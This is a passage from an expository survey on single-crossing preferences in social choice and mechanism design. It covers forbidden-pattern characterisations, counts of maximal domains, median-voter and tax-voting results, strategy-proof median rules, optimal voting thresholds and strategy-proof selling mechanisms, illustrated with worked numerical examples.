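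The other pattern has three rankings, each disagreeing with both of the others on some pair. In abc, bca and cab, only the first ranking prefers a to c, only the second prefers b to a, and only the third prefers c to b. In a list of three, the middle ranking cannot be alone on any pair, because the order of that pair would switch and then switch back. Since each of these rankings is alone on some pair, none can go in the middle. Saporiti gives an example that is single-peaked. With the options renamed, it consists of bcda, dcba and cbad, which are alone in preferring b to c, d to c and a to d, respectively.

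Excluding the two patterns is enough to ensure that the rankings can be arranged on a line. Each pair of options splits the rankings into those that place one option higher and those that place the other higher. If the four-ranking pattern is absent, these splits fit on a single tree, with the rankings at its nodes and each split cutting one branch. If the tree had three or more ends, the rankings at any three of them would form the three-ranking pattern, because each would disagree with the other two on some pair. Without that pattern, the tree has only two ends, so it is a line.

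The patterns involve at most six options and four rankings, and Baharav and colleagues use this to find one quickly. They divide the options of a failing set into seven groups. A pattern has options in at most six groups, so at least one group can be dropped and the set will still fail. They use the sorting test to find such a group. They repeat this, first with the options and then with the rankings, shrinking the set by about a seventh each time until only a few of each remain. The total running time is still proportional to nm√(log m).

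A similar condition requires that people and options can be placed on a line so that everyone prefers the options closer to them. Preferences that meet this condition are both single-peaked and single-crossing, but Chen and Woeginger (2015) prove in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain* that no finite list of forbidden patterns identifies them.

The list also becomes infinite if we know only which options each voter approves of, and ask whether those approvals could come from single-crossing rankings. *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (2023) proves this with options arranged in a ring, where each voter approves of two neighbouring options. With four or more options, no single-crossing rankings fit the approvals, but some do once we remove any voter or option. The list therefore needs a separate pattern for each size of ring.

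### How many single-crossing domains are there?

A single-peaked or single-crossing domain is maximal if no ranking can be added without losing that property. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, point out that all maximal single-peaked domains with the same number of options are identical once we rename the options. This is not true of maximal single-crossing domains, even with three options. Every option is ranked first at least once in abc, bac, bca, cba, but only a and c are ever ranked first in abc, acb, cab, cba, and renaming cannot change how many options are ranked first.

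Faliszewski and colleagues leave open how many different maximal single-crossing domains there are. *Map of Elections* (2024) gives the formula

(m(m−1)/2)! / (1^(m−1) · 3^(m−2) · … · (2m−3)¹),

which equals 2, 16 and 768 for three, four and five options. The formula counts the ways to get from a given ranking to its reverse by swapping neighbours, with each pair swapped once. *Map of Elections* presents this as the number of domains that remain different after renaming, but that is too high for four or more options. We can read the same domain from either end, and after renaming, the two readings usually give two different sequences of swaps. For four options, the 16 sequences form 8 such pairs, so there are only 8 different domains. For five options there are 384. With three options, both sequences are the same from either end, so the number remains 2.

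These sequences also let us draw a single-crossing domain at random. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) start from one ranking and repeatedly swap two neighbours that are still in their original order. They choose each swap with a probability proportional to the number of sequences that continue from it, so that every sequence is equally likely. Of the 16 sequences from abcd, 5 start by swapping a and b, 6 by swapping b and c, and 5 by swapping c and d, so these swaps have probabilities 5/16, 6/16 and 5/16. The method is slow for more than a few options because it must first consider all m! rankings.

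The outer diversity of a domain measures how well it covers the whole range of possible rankings. Each of the m! rankings of m options has a distance from the domain, which is the number of pairs it orders differently from the closest ranking in the domain, divided by the total number of pairs, m(m−1)/2. If A is the average distance, the outer diversity is 1 − 2A. It is 1 when the domain contains every ranking and 0 when it contains only one, since a random ranking disagrees with any given ranking on half of the pairs on average.

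The domain abc, bac, bca, cba omits only acb and cab, each of which is one swap away from a ranking in it. A is therefore (2/6)/3 = 1/9, and the outer diversity is 0.78. The seven rankings of four options that Panda and colleagues list have an outer diversity of 0.61. Adding bcda gives the full single-peaked domain but raises the outer diversity only to 0.64.

Faliszewski and colleagues computed the outer diversity of randomly drawn single-crossing domains with three to nine options, up to 1,000 domains at a time. They found that it falls quickly as the number of options grows, and proved that it tends to 0. A single-crossing domain over m options contains only about m²/2 of the m! possible rankings. With ten options, for instance, it contains at most 46 of 3,628,800 rankings, and most of the others are far from all 46. Unrelated rankings will therefore almost never be single-crossing, so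 a modeller needs a reason, such as differences in income, to expect the condition to hold.

### Testing for single crossing in housing swaps

The tests described so far require complete rankings. In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, Salman, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) study a case where rankings are not observed. A public authority assigns homes, the tenants exchange them, and an analyst sees only who had which home before and after. They ask whether the final allocation could be stable under some set of single-crossing rankings. An allocation is stable if no group of tenants could have traded their original homes among themselves and all ended up better off than they are under that allocation.

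The analyst sorts the households into types, for example by income, and assumes that all households of one type rank the homes the same way. Without this assumption the data could never contradict stability, since each household might like its final home best. The analyst also orders the types from highest to lowest and the homes by quality. Single crossing then means that if one type prefers the better of two homes, so does every higher type.

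One number, the crossing point, describes how all the types rank a pair of homes. It is the number of types, counting down from the highest, that prefer the better home. Suppose there are three types and three homes a, b and c, from best to worst. If the crossing points are 2 for a and b, 1 for b and c, and 2 for a and c, then the types, from highest to lowest, rank the homes abc, acb and cba.

The crossing point for a and c must lie between the other two or equal one of them. If it were 2 while the other two were 1, the second type would prefer a to c, c to b and b to a, which is not a ranking. Salman and colleagues prove that meeting this condition for every three homes is also enough to make all the rankings consistent. The menu of bundles at the start met the same condition, since a and c switch at θ = 1, between the other two switching values of 0.5 and 1.5.

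Nobody has to give up a home for one they like less, so each move limits the possible crossing points. Under single crossing, if a household of the third-highest type moves from the worse home of a pair to the better one, at least three types must prefer the better home. If a household of the second-highest type moves the other way, at most one type can prefer the better home. These limits contradict each other, so data containing both moves rule out single crossing.

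If the moves don't contradict each other, the analyst looks for a full set of crossing points that makes the outcome stable. To check a set, the analyst draws an arrow from household i to household j whenever i prefers j's original home to its own current one. The outcome is stable exactly when the arrows form no cycle, since the households in a cycle could all gain by passing their original homes around it.

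Data from the London borough of Lambeth contain 6 household types and 6 kinds of home. Each of the 15 pairs of homes has 7 possible crossing points, which gives about 5 × 10¹² combinations, compared with about 10¹⁷ ways to assign a ranking to each type. If the number of homes stays fixed while the number of households grows, the test's running time grows only polynomially. Without single crossing, the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for all cases.

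Salman and colleagues applied their tests to 2,266 individuals in 18 English local authorities, and each single-crossing test took less than a second on a computer. They don't treat the results as conclusive about English housing, because the records don't identify tenants and the moves had to be reconstructed. A rejection could also mean that households of the same type have different tastes, or that the chosen order of types or homes is wrong.

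### Recovering a population from its choices

Suppose an observer knows only how often people choose each option from each menu. In a random utility model, these frequencies come from the shares of the population that hold each ranking. In general, different populations can produce the same frequencies. For example, suppose half of one population ranks the options bcad, from best to worst, and the other half ranks them cbda. In a second population, half rank them bcda and half cbad. In both populations, half choose b and half choose c when both are available, and everyone chooses whichever of the two is available when the other is not. When only a and d are available, half choose each, so the frequencies are the same in both populations for every menu.

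In *Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (2017), Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu fix an order of the options in advance. They allow a set of rankings only if the rankings can also be ordered so that, whenever two of them disagree about a pair of options, the higher ranking prefers the larger option. Suppose the options are a, b, c and d, from smallest to largest, and each ranking is written from best to worst. The rankings bcad and cbda are allowed together because cbda prefers the larger option wherever the two disagree. The rankings cbad and bcda are not, because cbad prefers the larger of b and c, while bcda prefers the larger of a and d.

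Under this restriction, choices between pairs of options reveal how rankings are distributed in the population. Everyone who prefers the smaller option of a pair comes before the point in the order where preference switches to the larger one, so the share of people who choose the smaller option equals the combined share of all rankings before that point.

For example, suppose that 20 per cent choose a over b, 50 per cent choose a over c, and 90 per cent choose b over c. We start with abc and switch the pairs in order of these percentages.

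| Ranking | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 20 | 20% |
| bac | 50 − 20 | 30% |
| bca | 90 − 50 | 40% |
| cba | 100 − 90 | 10% |

No other single-crossing population with this order of options gives the same frequencies. The percentages also determine which rankings occur. If 90 per cent chose a over b and 20 per cent chose b over c, b and c would switch first, and the list would be abc, acb, cab, cba.

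Choices from larger menus can contradict the model. In the example, the model predicts that 20 per cent choose a from all three options, 70 per cent choose b and 10 per cent choose c. Adding c to the menu of a and b takes customers only from b, its neighbour in the order, and leaves the share of a at 20 per cent. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu call this property centrality. It requires that whenever some people choose the middle of three options, removing one outer option leaves the share of the other unchanged. They prove that frequencies fit the model if and only if they satisfy centrality and adding an option to a menu never increases the share of an option already on it.

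## What does the order do for voting?

Suppose three voters rank three options abc, bca and cab. Two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another one, which is called a majority cycle. If the group holds a series of pairwise votes, the result depends on which pair it votes on first, so the person who sets the agenda can decide the outcome. If the first vote is between a and b, a wins and then loses to c. If it is between b and c, b wins and then loses to a.

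These three rankings form one of the two patterns that cannot occur in a single-crossing set, so voters with single-crossing rankings never produce this cycle. We can also use the order of the voters to work out how the majority ranks every pair of options.

### The median voter

An odd number n of voters with single-crossing rankings can be lined up so that the preference between any two alternatives switches at most once along the line. The median voter has (n − 1)/2 voters on each side. If she prefers x to y, everyone who prefers y is on the same side of her. All the voters on her other side therefore agree with her, and together with her they number (n + 1)/2, which is a majority.

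The same argument works for every pair of options, so the majority always agrees with the median voter. Since her preferences form a ranking, the majority's do too. For example, if five voters rank the options abc, abc, bac, cba and cba, the median voter ranks them bac. The majority prefers b to a, a to c and b to c, each by three votes to two, so b wins even though only one voter puts it first.

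Rothstein proved this result in 1991 and called it the representative voter theorem. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several conditions economists had used to guarantee a majority winner either imply the single-crossing condition for rankings or are equivalent to it.

With an even number of voters, two voters are in the middle of the order. If both prefer x to y, so does a majority. If they disagree, the voters split evenly and the vote is a tie. Majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

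Single-peaked rankings also guarantee a winner, the median of the voters' top options, but not a representative voter. For example, the rankings acbd, abdc and bacd are single-peaked when the options are ordered c, a, b, d. The majority ranking is abcd, which none of the three voters has.

### A vote on income tax

A linear income tax takes the same share of everyone's earnings and pays everyone the same lump sum. Roberts (1977) studied majority votes on such taxes in *Voting over income tax schedules*. In a simple version that Saporiti works through, everyone has the same wage and taste for leisure, but some have less time available for work.

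Suppose five people work 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 regular hours at a wage of 1. Each can also work 10 extra hours but values the lost leisure at 0.70 per hour, and so works the extra hours only if the tax rate is below 30 per cent. The government returns all the revenue in equal lump sums. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, average earnings are 50 and the lump sum is 10. At 40 and 60 per cent, average earnings are 40 and the lump sums are 16 and 24.

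The table shows each person's income after tax, including the lump sum and the value of any leisure gained by not working the extra hours.

| Regular hours | 20% | 40% | 60% | Ranking of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 29 | 35 | 60, 40, 20 |
| 20 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 60, 40, 20 |
| 30 | 42 | 41 | 43 | 60, 20, 40 |
| 50 | 58 | 53 | 51 | 20, 40, 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 77 | 67 | 20, 40, 60 |

The person with 30 hours likes the 40 per cent rate least. It is high enough to make everyone give up the extra hours, but it funds a much smaller lump sum than the 60 per cent rate. The rankings are single-crossing, because each pair of rates switches order only once as hours increase. They are not single-peaked in any order of the rates, because each of the three rates comes last in someone's ranking. The person with 30 hours is the median voter, so the majority ranks 60 per cent first, 20 per cent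 second and 40 per cent third.

The winning rate depends on how far the median voter's earnings fall below the average. If the third person worked 36 regular hours and the fifth 84, average earnings would stay the same, but the median voter would prefer 20 per cent (46.8) to 60 per cent (45.4), and 20 per cent would win. *Borda optimal taxation of labour income* (2022) reports the general finding that the winning rate in votes on linear taxes rises with the ratio of mean to median income, at least when the government has no spending of its own to finance.

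In *Equilibrium Tax Rates and Income Redistribution*, Agranov and Palfrey tested a closely related model in the laboratory. Greater wage inequality led to much higher tax rates, and the average rate the groups adopted was almost exactly the rate the model predicts the median-wage worker would want.

### Schemes with two components

A linear tax has two components, the rate and the lump sum, and when options differ in two ways, there is often no majority winner. In the example, the voters choose only the rate, because the government's budget then determines the lump sum. But they would still have a representative voter if the menu included other combinations, such as a high rate with a small lump sum because the government spends part of the revenue on defence.

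A diagram with the rate on the horizontal axis and the lump sum on the vertical one shows why. It is much like the diagram of bundles, since everyone dislikes a higher rate and likes a larger lump sum. If the rate rises slightly, the lump sum must rise by a person's earnings times the change in the rate to keep her equally well off. A person who earns 50 needs about 0.5 for one percentage point, and a person who earns 100 needs about 1. Higher earners therefore have steeper indifference curves.

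If the order of people by income is the same under every tax scheme, the slopes have the same order everywhere, and any two people's curves cross at most once. Roberts called this fixed order of incomes hierarchical adherence. Mirrlees's assumption (B) has a similar effect because it ensures that, whatever the tax, a more skilled person never earns less before tax than a less skilled one. Voters can then be ordered by earning power, and the median earner's favourite combination of rate and lump sum wins.

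*Voting over flat taxes in an endowment economy* (1996) considers a different pair of components, a tax rate and an exemption, which is the amount a person may earn before paying tax. Incomes are fixed. Suppose they are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80, and the tax must raise 20. The person with 60 pays 6.00 with no exemption, 7.27 with an exemption of 20, and 6.67 with an exemption of 40. She likes the middle exemption least, so her preferences are not single-peaked along the exemption levels. The article proves that a majority winner still exists. Raising the exemption and the rate together lowers the tax bills of taxpayers up to a certain income and raises the bills of everyone above it, so income again orders the voters.

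Nonlinear taxes can destroy this order by singling out particular incomes. Suppose three people have low, middle and high incomes. Plan a moves 1 from the high earner to the low earner, plan b moves 1 from the middle earner to the high earner, and plan c moves 1 from the low earner to the middle earner. The low earner ranks the plans abc, the high earner bca and the middle earner cab, which is the cycle from the beginning. In a model by Kramer and Snyder, voters who care only about the fairness of the income distribution do not produce such a cycle, because the fairest tax is always linear and some linear tax is a majority equilibrium.

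### Representative voters without single crossing

A set of rankings has the representative voter property if, in every odd-sized group of voters with rankings from the set, some voter's ranking is the majority ranking. In *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, Puppe and Slinko (2015) proved that single-crossing sets have this property and that the only others are certain sets of exactly four rankings.

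Their proof uses the idea of neighbouring rankings. One ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other, and two rankings in a set are neighbours if no other ranking in the set lies between them. If a ranking in the set has three neighbours, and three voters each hold a different one of those neighbours, then the majority ranking is the original ranking, which none of the three voters holds. This happened with acbd, abdc and bacd, which are all neighbours of abcd.

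If the property holds, each ranking can have at most two neighbours, so the rankings form either a line, which is a single-crossing list, or a ring. Puppe and Slinko show that the only rings with the property have four members.

The rankings abc, acb, bca and cba form such a ring. Each puts a first or last, and they otherwise differ only in whether b is above c, so the majority ranking depends on two yes-or-no questions. Any two majorities in the same group have at least one voter in common, so some voter is on the winning side of both questions, and her ranking is the majority ranking. Three majorities need not have a voter in common, so the argument doesn't extend to three independent questions.

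A set of rankings doesn't need a representative voter to avoid cycles. The largest cycle-free set for four options has nine rankings, while a single-crossing set has at most seven. Puppe and Slinko also show that a full single-crossing list can take in another ranking without allowing cycles if and only if two consecutive swaps in the list have no option in common. Panda and colleagues give a list from abcd to dcba in which b and c swap immediately before a and d do, so a ranking such as bcda can be added.

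### Strategy-proof voting rules

The representative voter theorem assumes that people vote according to their true rankings, but in general they may do better by lying. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may have any ranking of three or more possible outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets her way. Restricting the rankings to a single-crossing set allows many other strategy-proof rules.

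Suppose a town can build 0, 1, 2 or 3 parks, labelled options a, b, c and d. Each resident would pay 0.25 towards the first park, 0.30 towards the second and 0.50 towards the third. A resident values every park at the same amount v, which is between 0 and 1 and can differ between residents, and ranks the options by total value minus total payment. As v rises, the ranking moves through the same list of seven rankings, from abcd to dcba. Five residents vote.

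| Value of a park | Ranking | Top option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | abcd | a |
| 0.26 | bacd | b |
| 0.29 | bcad | b |
| 0.60 | dcba | d |
| 0.90 | dcba | d |

The town writes four fixed ballots into the rule in advance: a, c, d and d. Together with the residents' top options, they make the list a, a, b, b, c, d, d, d, d. The rule picks the median, which is c, so the town builds two parks.

The resident with v = 0.29 would rather have one park, which is worth 0.04 to her after payment, than two, which are worth 0.03. If she claims that her favourite is a, the list becomes a, a, a, b, c, d, d, d, d, and the median is still c. The median is also c if she claims c. If she claims d, the median becomes d, and three parks leave her with −0.18.

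A rule is anonymous if the outcome doesn't depend on which voter made which report, and unanimous if it picks an option whenever all voters put it first. Saporiti proved that, for n voters with rankings from a maximal single-crossing domain, a rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof if and only if it always picks the median of the n reported top options and n − 1 fixed ballots, where each fixed ballot is the top option of some ranking in the domain.

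The rule takes the median in the order of the options, where higher rankings favour larger options. There are always 2n − 1 ballots, an odd number, so the median exists even when n is even. If n is odd and the rule places half of the fixed ballots on the smallest option and half on the largest, the median is the median voter's top option. A strategy-proof rule can therefore select the majority winner. If n is even, the rule places an extra fixed ballot at one end, which breaks the tie between the two middle voters.

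The kth smallest fixed ballot is the option the rule picks when k voters ask for the largest option and everyone else asks for the smallest. In the town, if one resident wants three parks and the other four want none, the rule picks no parks. If two residents want three parks and the rest want none, it picks two parks, and if three do, it picks three.

To see why nobody gains by lying, suppose the rule picks x and a voter's top option is smaller than x. Changing her report can only move the median up, to some larger option y. Some ranking in the domain has x at the top, and her ranking must be below it in the order because she prefers a smaller option to x. That ranking puts x ahead of the larger option y, so every ranking below it does too, including hers. The same reasoning applies if her top option is larger than x. Saporiti shows that no group of voters can all gain by lying together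 either.

Both the proof and the result would fail if a fixed ballot could be an option that nobody puts first. Suppose three people with 10, 35 and 90 regular hours vote on the three tax schemes above on behalf of a larger population. Their top options are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. With fixed ballots at 40 and 60 per cent, the median is 40 per cent. This is the worst outcome for the person with 35 hours, who gets 46 at 20 per cent, 44 at 40 per cent and 45 at 60 per cent. By claiming to like 60 per cent best, that person moves the median to 60 per cent and gains 1.

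A rate of 40 per cent can therefore never win under a rule that meets Saporiti's conditions. More generally, once we leave out the options that such a rule never picks, voters' rankings of the remaining options are single-peaked.

The domain must be maximal for the theorem to hold. If it contains only the orderings abc and cba, two voters could use a rule that picks b whenever they disagree, even though neither ranks b first. The rule is anonymous and unanimous, and nobody gains by lying, since a voter who imitates the other gets their own last choice instead of b.

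### Why only the top options matter

Saporiti's rules use only the top option in each voter's ranking. He derives this property from strategy-proofness rather than assuming it, and the derivation takes up most of his proof.

Suppose two voters have rankings from the list abc, bac, bca, cba. Suppose also that a unanimous rule, when the first voter reports abc, picks a if the second reports bac and c if the second reports bca, even though both of those rankings have b at the top. If the true rankings are abc and bca, the first voter can report bac instead. Both reports then have b at the top, so the rule must pick b, which the first voter prefers to c.

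The same idea works for any two voters and any maximal single-crossing domain in which each option is someone's favourite. Suppose the second voter reports one of two rankings that both put m first, and the outcome is x for one and y for the other. If m lies between x and y, the first voter gains in at least one of the two cases by naming m as her own favourite. She prefers m to the larger of x and y if her true favourite is m or smaller, and to the smaller if it is m or larger.

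If x and y lie on the same side of m, the second voter must prefer x to y under one of his rankings and y to x under the other, or he would gain by switching reports. Two rankings with the same top option can disagree in this way only if the option closer to m, x or y, is nobody's favourite. This case can arise in domains that are not single-peaked, and it is the difficult part of the proof. Saporiti uses the maximality of the domain to find further rankings under which a voter would gain by lying. With more than two voters, he reduces the problem to cases with only two different top options.

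Saporiti shows that, for each voter, if the other voters' reports are held fixed, the outcome is the median of three options: the voter's top option, the outcome if she reported the lowest ranking in the domain, and the outcome if she reported the highest.

### Choosing the fixed ballots

With five voters and four options, there are 35 ways to place four fixed ballots, and each gives a different voting rule. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016) work out which placement gives voters the highest total utility on average. In 1991, 658 members of the German parliament took part in choosing between four proposals for the seat of government. With that many voters and options, there would have been 47,698,420 such rules.

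If the town instead asked residents for their values and built the number of parks that is best for the average value, a resident could gain by exaggerating. The average for the five residents is 0.43, and a park is worth building if its cost per person is below that, so the town would build two. But if the resident with v = 0.60 claimed a value of 1, the average would rise to 0.51 and the town would build a third park, increasing her utility from 0.65 to 0.75. Francis Galton made the same objection to averages in a letter to *Nature* in 1907, warning that they give "cranks" influence in proportion to their crankiness.

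Gershkov and colleagues first show that fixed ballots are equivalent to a series of votes. The voters say yes or no to each option, from smallest to largest, until one gets enough yes votes. The number of yes votes an option needs is n minus the number of fixed ballots at that option or below it, so it never rises from one option to the next. For the ballots a, c, d and d, the votes go as follows.

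| Proposal | Yes votes required | Yes votes received |
|---|---|---|
| no parks | 4 | 1 |
| one park | 4 | 3 |
| two parks | 3 | 3 |

An honest voter says no until her favourite comes up, then says yes to it and everything after it. If the other voters are honest, nobody gains by voting differently. For instance, the resident with v = 0.29 could say no to two parks, but the town would then build three. The resident with v = 0.60 could say yes to one park, but the town would then stop at one instead of two.

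Gershkov and colleagues find the best number of votes to require. Voters' types, such as their values for a park, are independent draws from the same distribution. Some voters prefer option k to the next larger option, and the rest prefer the larger one. L is the average loss that the first group would suffer from moving to the larger option, and H is the average gain to the second group. If m of the n voters prefer k, stopping at k is better when mL is at least (n − m)H. The number of yes votes required to stop at k is therefore nH/(L + H), rounded up to a whole number.

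Suppose that the town's residents are equally likely to have any value v between 0 and 1. Those with v below 0.25 prefer no park to one. Their average value is 0.125, so they lose 0.125 on average from the first park. The others have an average value of 0.625 and gain 0.375. If four residents oppose the first park and one wants it, the total loss of 0.5 exceeds the gain of 0.375. If three oppose it and two want it, the loss is 0.375 and the gain is 0.75. So it should take four votes to stop at no parks. By the same calculation, it should take four votes to stop at one park and three to stop at two, so the best fixed ballots are a, c, d and d.

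For the five residents, this rule also does better than simple majority voting. Two parks give them a total utility of 1.55, while one park, the median resident's favourite, gives 0.90. But the rule can still fail to choose the best outcome because it uses only each resident's top option. If the last two residents both valued a park at 0.95, three parks would give a total of 2.40 and two parks 2.35, but the votes would be the same and the town would still build two.

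The result also assumes that each option is the favourite of some type, which makes the preferences single-peaked as well as single-crossing. It further assumes that the ratio H/(L + H) falls from each option to the next, since otherwise the formula could require more votes for a later option than for an earlier one. When utility is linear in the voter's type, many common distributions, including the uniform and the normal, satisfy this second assumption.

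Equivalently, the rule requires more support the further a change goes. Gershkov and colleagues point to similar rules in American states. In Nebraska, for example, a simple majority of the legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation, while larger increases of up to 5 per cent require three quarters of the votes.

In a very large electorate with linear utilities and independent types, a single threshold is nearly as good as the full set of thresholds. This threshold equals the share of voters whose type is below the average. If the type is income and incomes follow a lognormal distribution, as empirical studies often assume, the required majority is between 58 and 68 per cent for the levels of inequality in Western democracies. It exceeds one half because a few very high incomes pull the average above the median. When voters' types depend on a common circumstance, such as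 the state of the economy, a single threshold may not come close to the best outcome, however many voters there are.

### Voters outside the order

Saporiti's theorem restricts both the voters' true rankings and the rankings they may report. The second restriction can be relaxed, because if everyone's true ranking belongs to the domain, nobody gains under his rules by reporting a ranking outside it. A town clerk therefore doesn't have to reject ballots with rankings outside the domain.

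True rankings outside the domain are a more serious problem. Suppose the third resident's true ranking is bdca, perhaps because three parks would be enough to host a tournament and two would not. Her top option is still b, and the honest outcome is still two parks. But she now gains by claiming that her favourite is d, because the town then builds three.

Voters outside the order can also bring back majority cycles. The rankings abc and bca fit in one single-crossing order, but adding a third voter with cab creates a cycle. However, x still beats y overall if its margin over y among the voters in the order exceeds the number of voters outside it.

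Voters sometimes form several groups, each with its own order, as in Goswami's example of the square-root and cube-root buyers. De Donder gives conditions under which a majority winner still exists when preferences are single-crossing within each group but not across groups.

In *Top monotonicity*, Barberà and Moreno instead look for a condition weak enough to include both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences but strong enough to guarantee a winner. For rankings without ties, their condition requires that the options can be ordered so that, if another voter's top option y lies between your top option and some option z, you prefer y to z.

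Single-peaked rankings satisfy this condition because y is closer to your top option than z is. Single-crossing rankings satisfy it by the same argument that showed why nobody gains by lying. Under this condition, voters may rank the options that no voter puts first in almost any order relative to each other.

Let y be the median of the top options of an odd number of voters, and z any larger option. Every voter whose top option is y or smaller prefers y to z, and these voters are a majority. Similarly, the voters whose top option is y or larger are a majority, and they prefer y to any smaller option, so y beats every other option. But the condition doesn't guarantee a representative voter, whose own ranking matches the majority ranking. The rankings acbd, abdc and bacd satisfy the condition, but their majority ranking is abcd, which none of the three voters has.

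## How does the order simplify the design of a sale?

A vote has one outcome for everyone, but in a sale each buyer can get a different bundle. The seller must match bundles to preferences without observing the preferences. With one buyer, a mechanism assigns a bundle (t, q) to every preference she might report, and there are too many such mechanisms to compare one by one. The crossing order reduces the problem to choosing a list of bundles, which determines the preferences at which the buyer switches from one bundle to the next.

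### Higher preferences get larger bundles

Suppose a strategy-proof mechanism gives bundle x to a buyer with preference R′ and a different bundle y to a buyer with a higher preference R″. A buyer with either preference must find her own bundle at least as good as the other one, or she would report the other preference.

The two bundles must be diagonal, because buyers agree about every other pair, and whoever was due to get the worse bundle would lie.

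Suppose y were the smaller bundle. Since R′ ranks the larger bundle x at least as high as y, the comparison rule implies that the higher preference R″ ranks x strictly above y. But then a buyer with R″ would report R′ to get x. So y is the larger bundle.

Goswami calls a mechanism monotone if a higher preference never gets a smaller bundle. The proof that every strategy-proof mechanism is monotone needs no utility function. It uses only two preferences at a time, so it also works on domains with gaps.

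### Switching at the right preference

A monotone mechanism can still give buyers a reason to lie if it switches from one bundle to the next at the wrong preference. Suppose buyers have the preferences θq − t, where q is the quantity they get and t is what they pay. The seller gives one unit at a price of 1.5 to everyone with θ of at least 1.2, and gives everyone else nothing and charges them nothing. The buyer with θ = 1.2 pays 1.5 for something she values at 1.2, so she would rather report a lower θ.

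Goswami rules this out with a second condition. The indirect preference correspondence maps each preference R to the indifference curve of R through the bundle that the mechanism gives to R. It records how well off an honest buyer is, using a curve instead of a utility number.

The correspondence is continuous if, whenever a sequence of preferences rises or falls steadily towards a preference R, the bundles assigned to those preferences converge to one that a buyer with R finds exactly as good as the bundle they get. The mechanism may therefore jump from one bundle to another at R only if a buyer with R is indifferent between the two. In the example, the correspondence isn't continuous, because the bundle jumps from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1) at θ = 1.2 and the buyer there isn't indifferent.

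Every strategy-proof mechanism meets this condition. By monotonicity, the bundles along the sequence move in one direction and stay within bounds, so they converge to some z. If a buyer with R preferred z to her own bundle, she would also prefer the bundle assigned to some preference late in the sequence, and would report that preference. If she preferred her own bundle to z, buyers late in the sequence, whose preferences are almost the same as hers, would prefer her bundle to theirs and would report R.

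Continuity doesn't imply monotonicity either. Suppose buyers with θ up to 1 must buy the object for 1, buyers with θ between 1 and 2 get nothing and pay nothing, and buyers with θ of 2 or more buy it for 2. The correspondence is continuous because buying and not buying both give a utility of 0 at θ = 1 and θ = 2. But the buyer with θ = 3 would report 0.5 to get the lower price, and the buyer with θ = 0.5 would report 1.5 to avoid having to buy. Both examples follow Goswami's, with numbers filled in.

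### Finitely many outcomes

Goswami proves that a mechanism with finitely many outcomes, defined on a rich domain or a closed interval of such a domain, is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone and its indirect preference correspondence is continuous.

To see why they are enough, suppose the outcomes are a, b and c, from smallest to largest, and that each is assigned to more than one preference. By monotonicity, the preferences assigned a lie below those assigned b, which lie below those assigned c. The domain has no gaps, so a single preference R₁ separates the first two groups, and a single preference R₂ separates the last two.

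The outcome is always a just below R₁ and always b just above it. By continuity, R₁ ranks both a and b equal to the outcome at R₁, and therefore equal to each other. In the same way, R₂ ranks b and c equal.

A buyer between R₁ and R₂ prefers b to a because she is above R₁, and b to c because she is below R₂. She gets b, so she has no reason to lie. A buyer above R₂ prefers c to b. She is also above R₁, so she prefers b to a, and therefore c to a. The same reasoning applies to a buyer below R₁ and to longer lists.

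R₁ and R₂ are threshold preferences. In a rich domain, only one preference ranks two given diagonal bundles equal, so the seller's choice of bundles also determines the thresholds. The only choice left is what a buyer exactly at a threshold gets.

The theorem fails when the outcomes form a continuum. In Goswami's counterexample, θ lies between 1 and 2, and a buyer who reports θ pays (θ − 1)/3 to get the good with probability θ − 1. The mechanism is monotone and continuous, and every honest buyer gets a utility of at least 0. But every buyer with θ below 2 would report 2, because she would then get the good for certain and pay only 1/3. A buyer with θ = 1.5 gets a utility of 0.58 from honesty and 1.17 from reporting 2. With finitely many outcomes, the outcome can change only by jumping, and continuity determines where each jump must be. Here the outcome changes without jumping, so there are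 no jumps for continuity to restrict.

In *Strategy-proof Selling*, Goswami extends the result to infinite ranges that are countable and closed and have finitely many limit points. An example is a menu with probabilities 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, together with 1, if the payments converge to the payment for 1.

### Three outcomes

Suppose a seller offers (0, 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (1.5, 1). If a buyer's utility is θq − t, the first threshold is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the second is (1.5 − 0.6)/0.5 = 1.8. Buyers with θ below 1.2 take nothing, those between 1.2 and 1.8 pay 0.6 for a 50% chance of getting the object, and those above 1.8 pay 1.5 to get it for certain.

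Under θq − t², the thresholds are 0.6²/0.5 = 0.72 and (1.5² − 0.6²)/0.5 = 3.78. They are further apart because each extra unit of payment lowers a buyer's utility more than the last, so many buyers accept the first 0.6 but few accept another 0.9.

If the middle outcome costs 0.9 instead of 0.6, the thresholds change as follows.

| Preferences | Middle outcome | First threshold | Second threshold |
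|---|---|---|---|
| θq − t | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| θq − t² | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.72 | 3.78 |
| θq − t | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| θq − t² | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.62 | 2.88 |

In the third row, the thresholds are in the wrong order. A buyer needs θ of at least 1.8 to prefer the even chance to nothing, but everyone with θ above 1.2 prefers the whole object to the even chance. Nobody chooses the even chance, so no strategy-proof mechanism for these buyers can include it alongside the other two outcomes. Buyers switch from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1) at θ = 1.5. In the fourth row, buyers with θ between 1.62 and 2.88 choose the even chance. Whether a list of bundles can be the range of a strategy-proof mechanism therefore depends on the domain.

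### Revenue and the existence of a best mechanism

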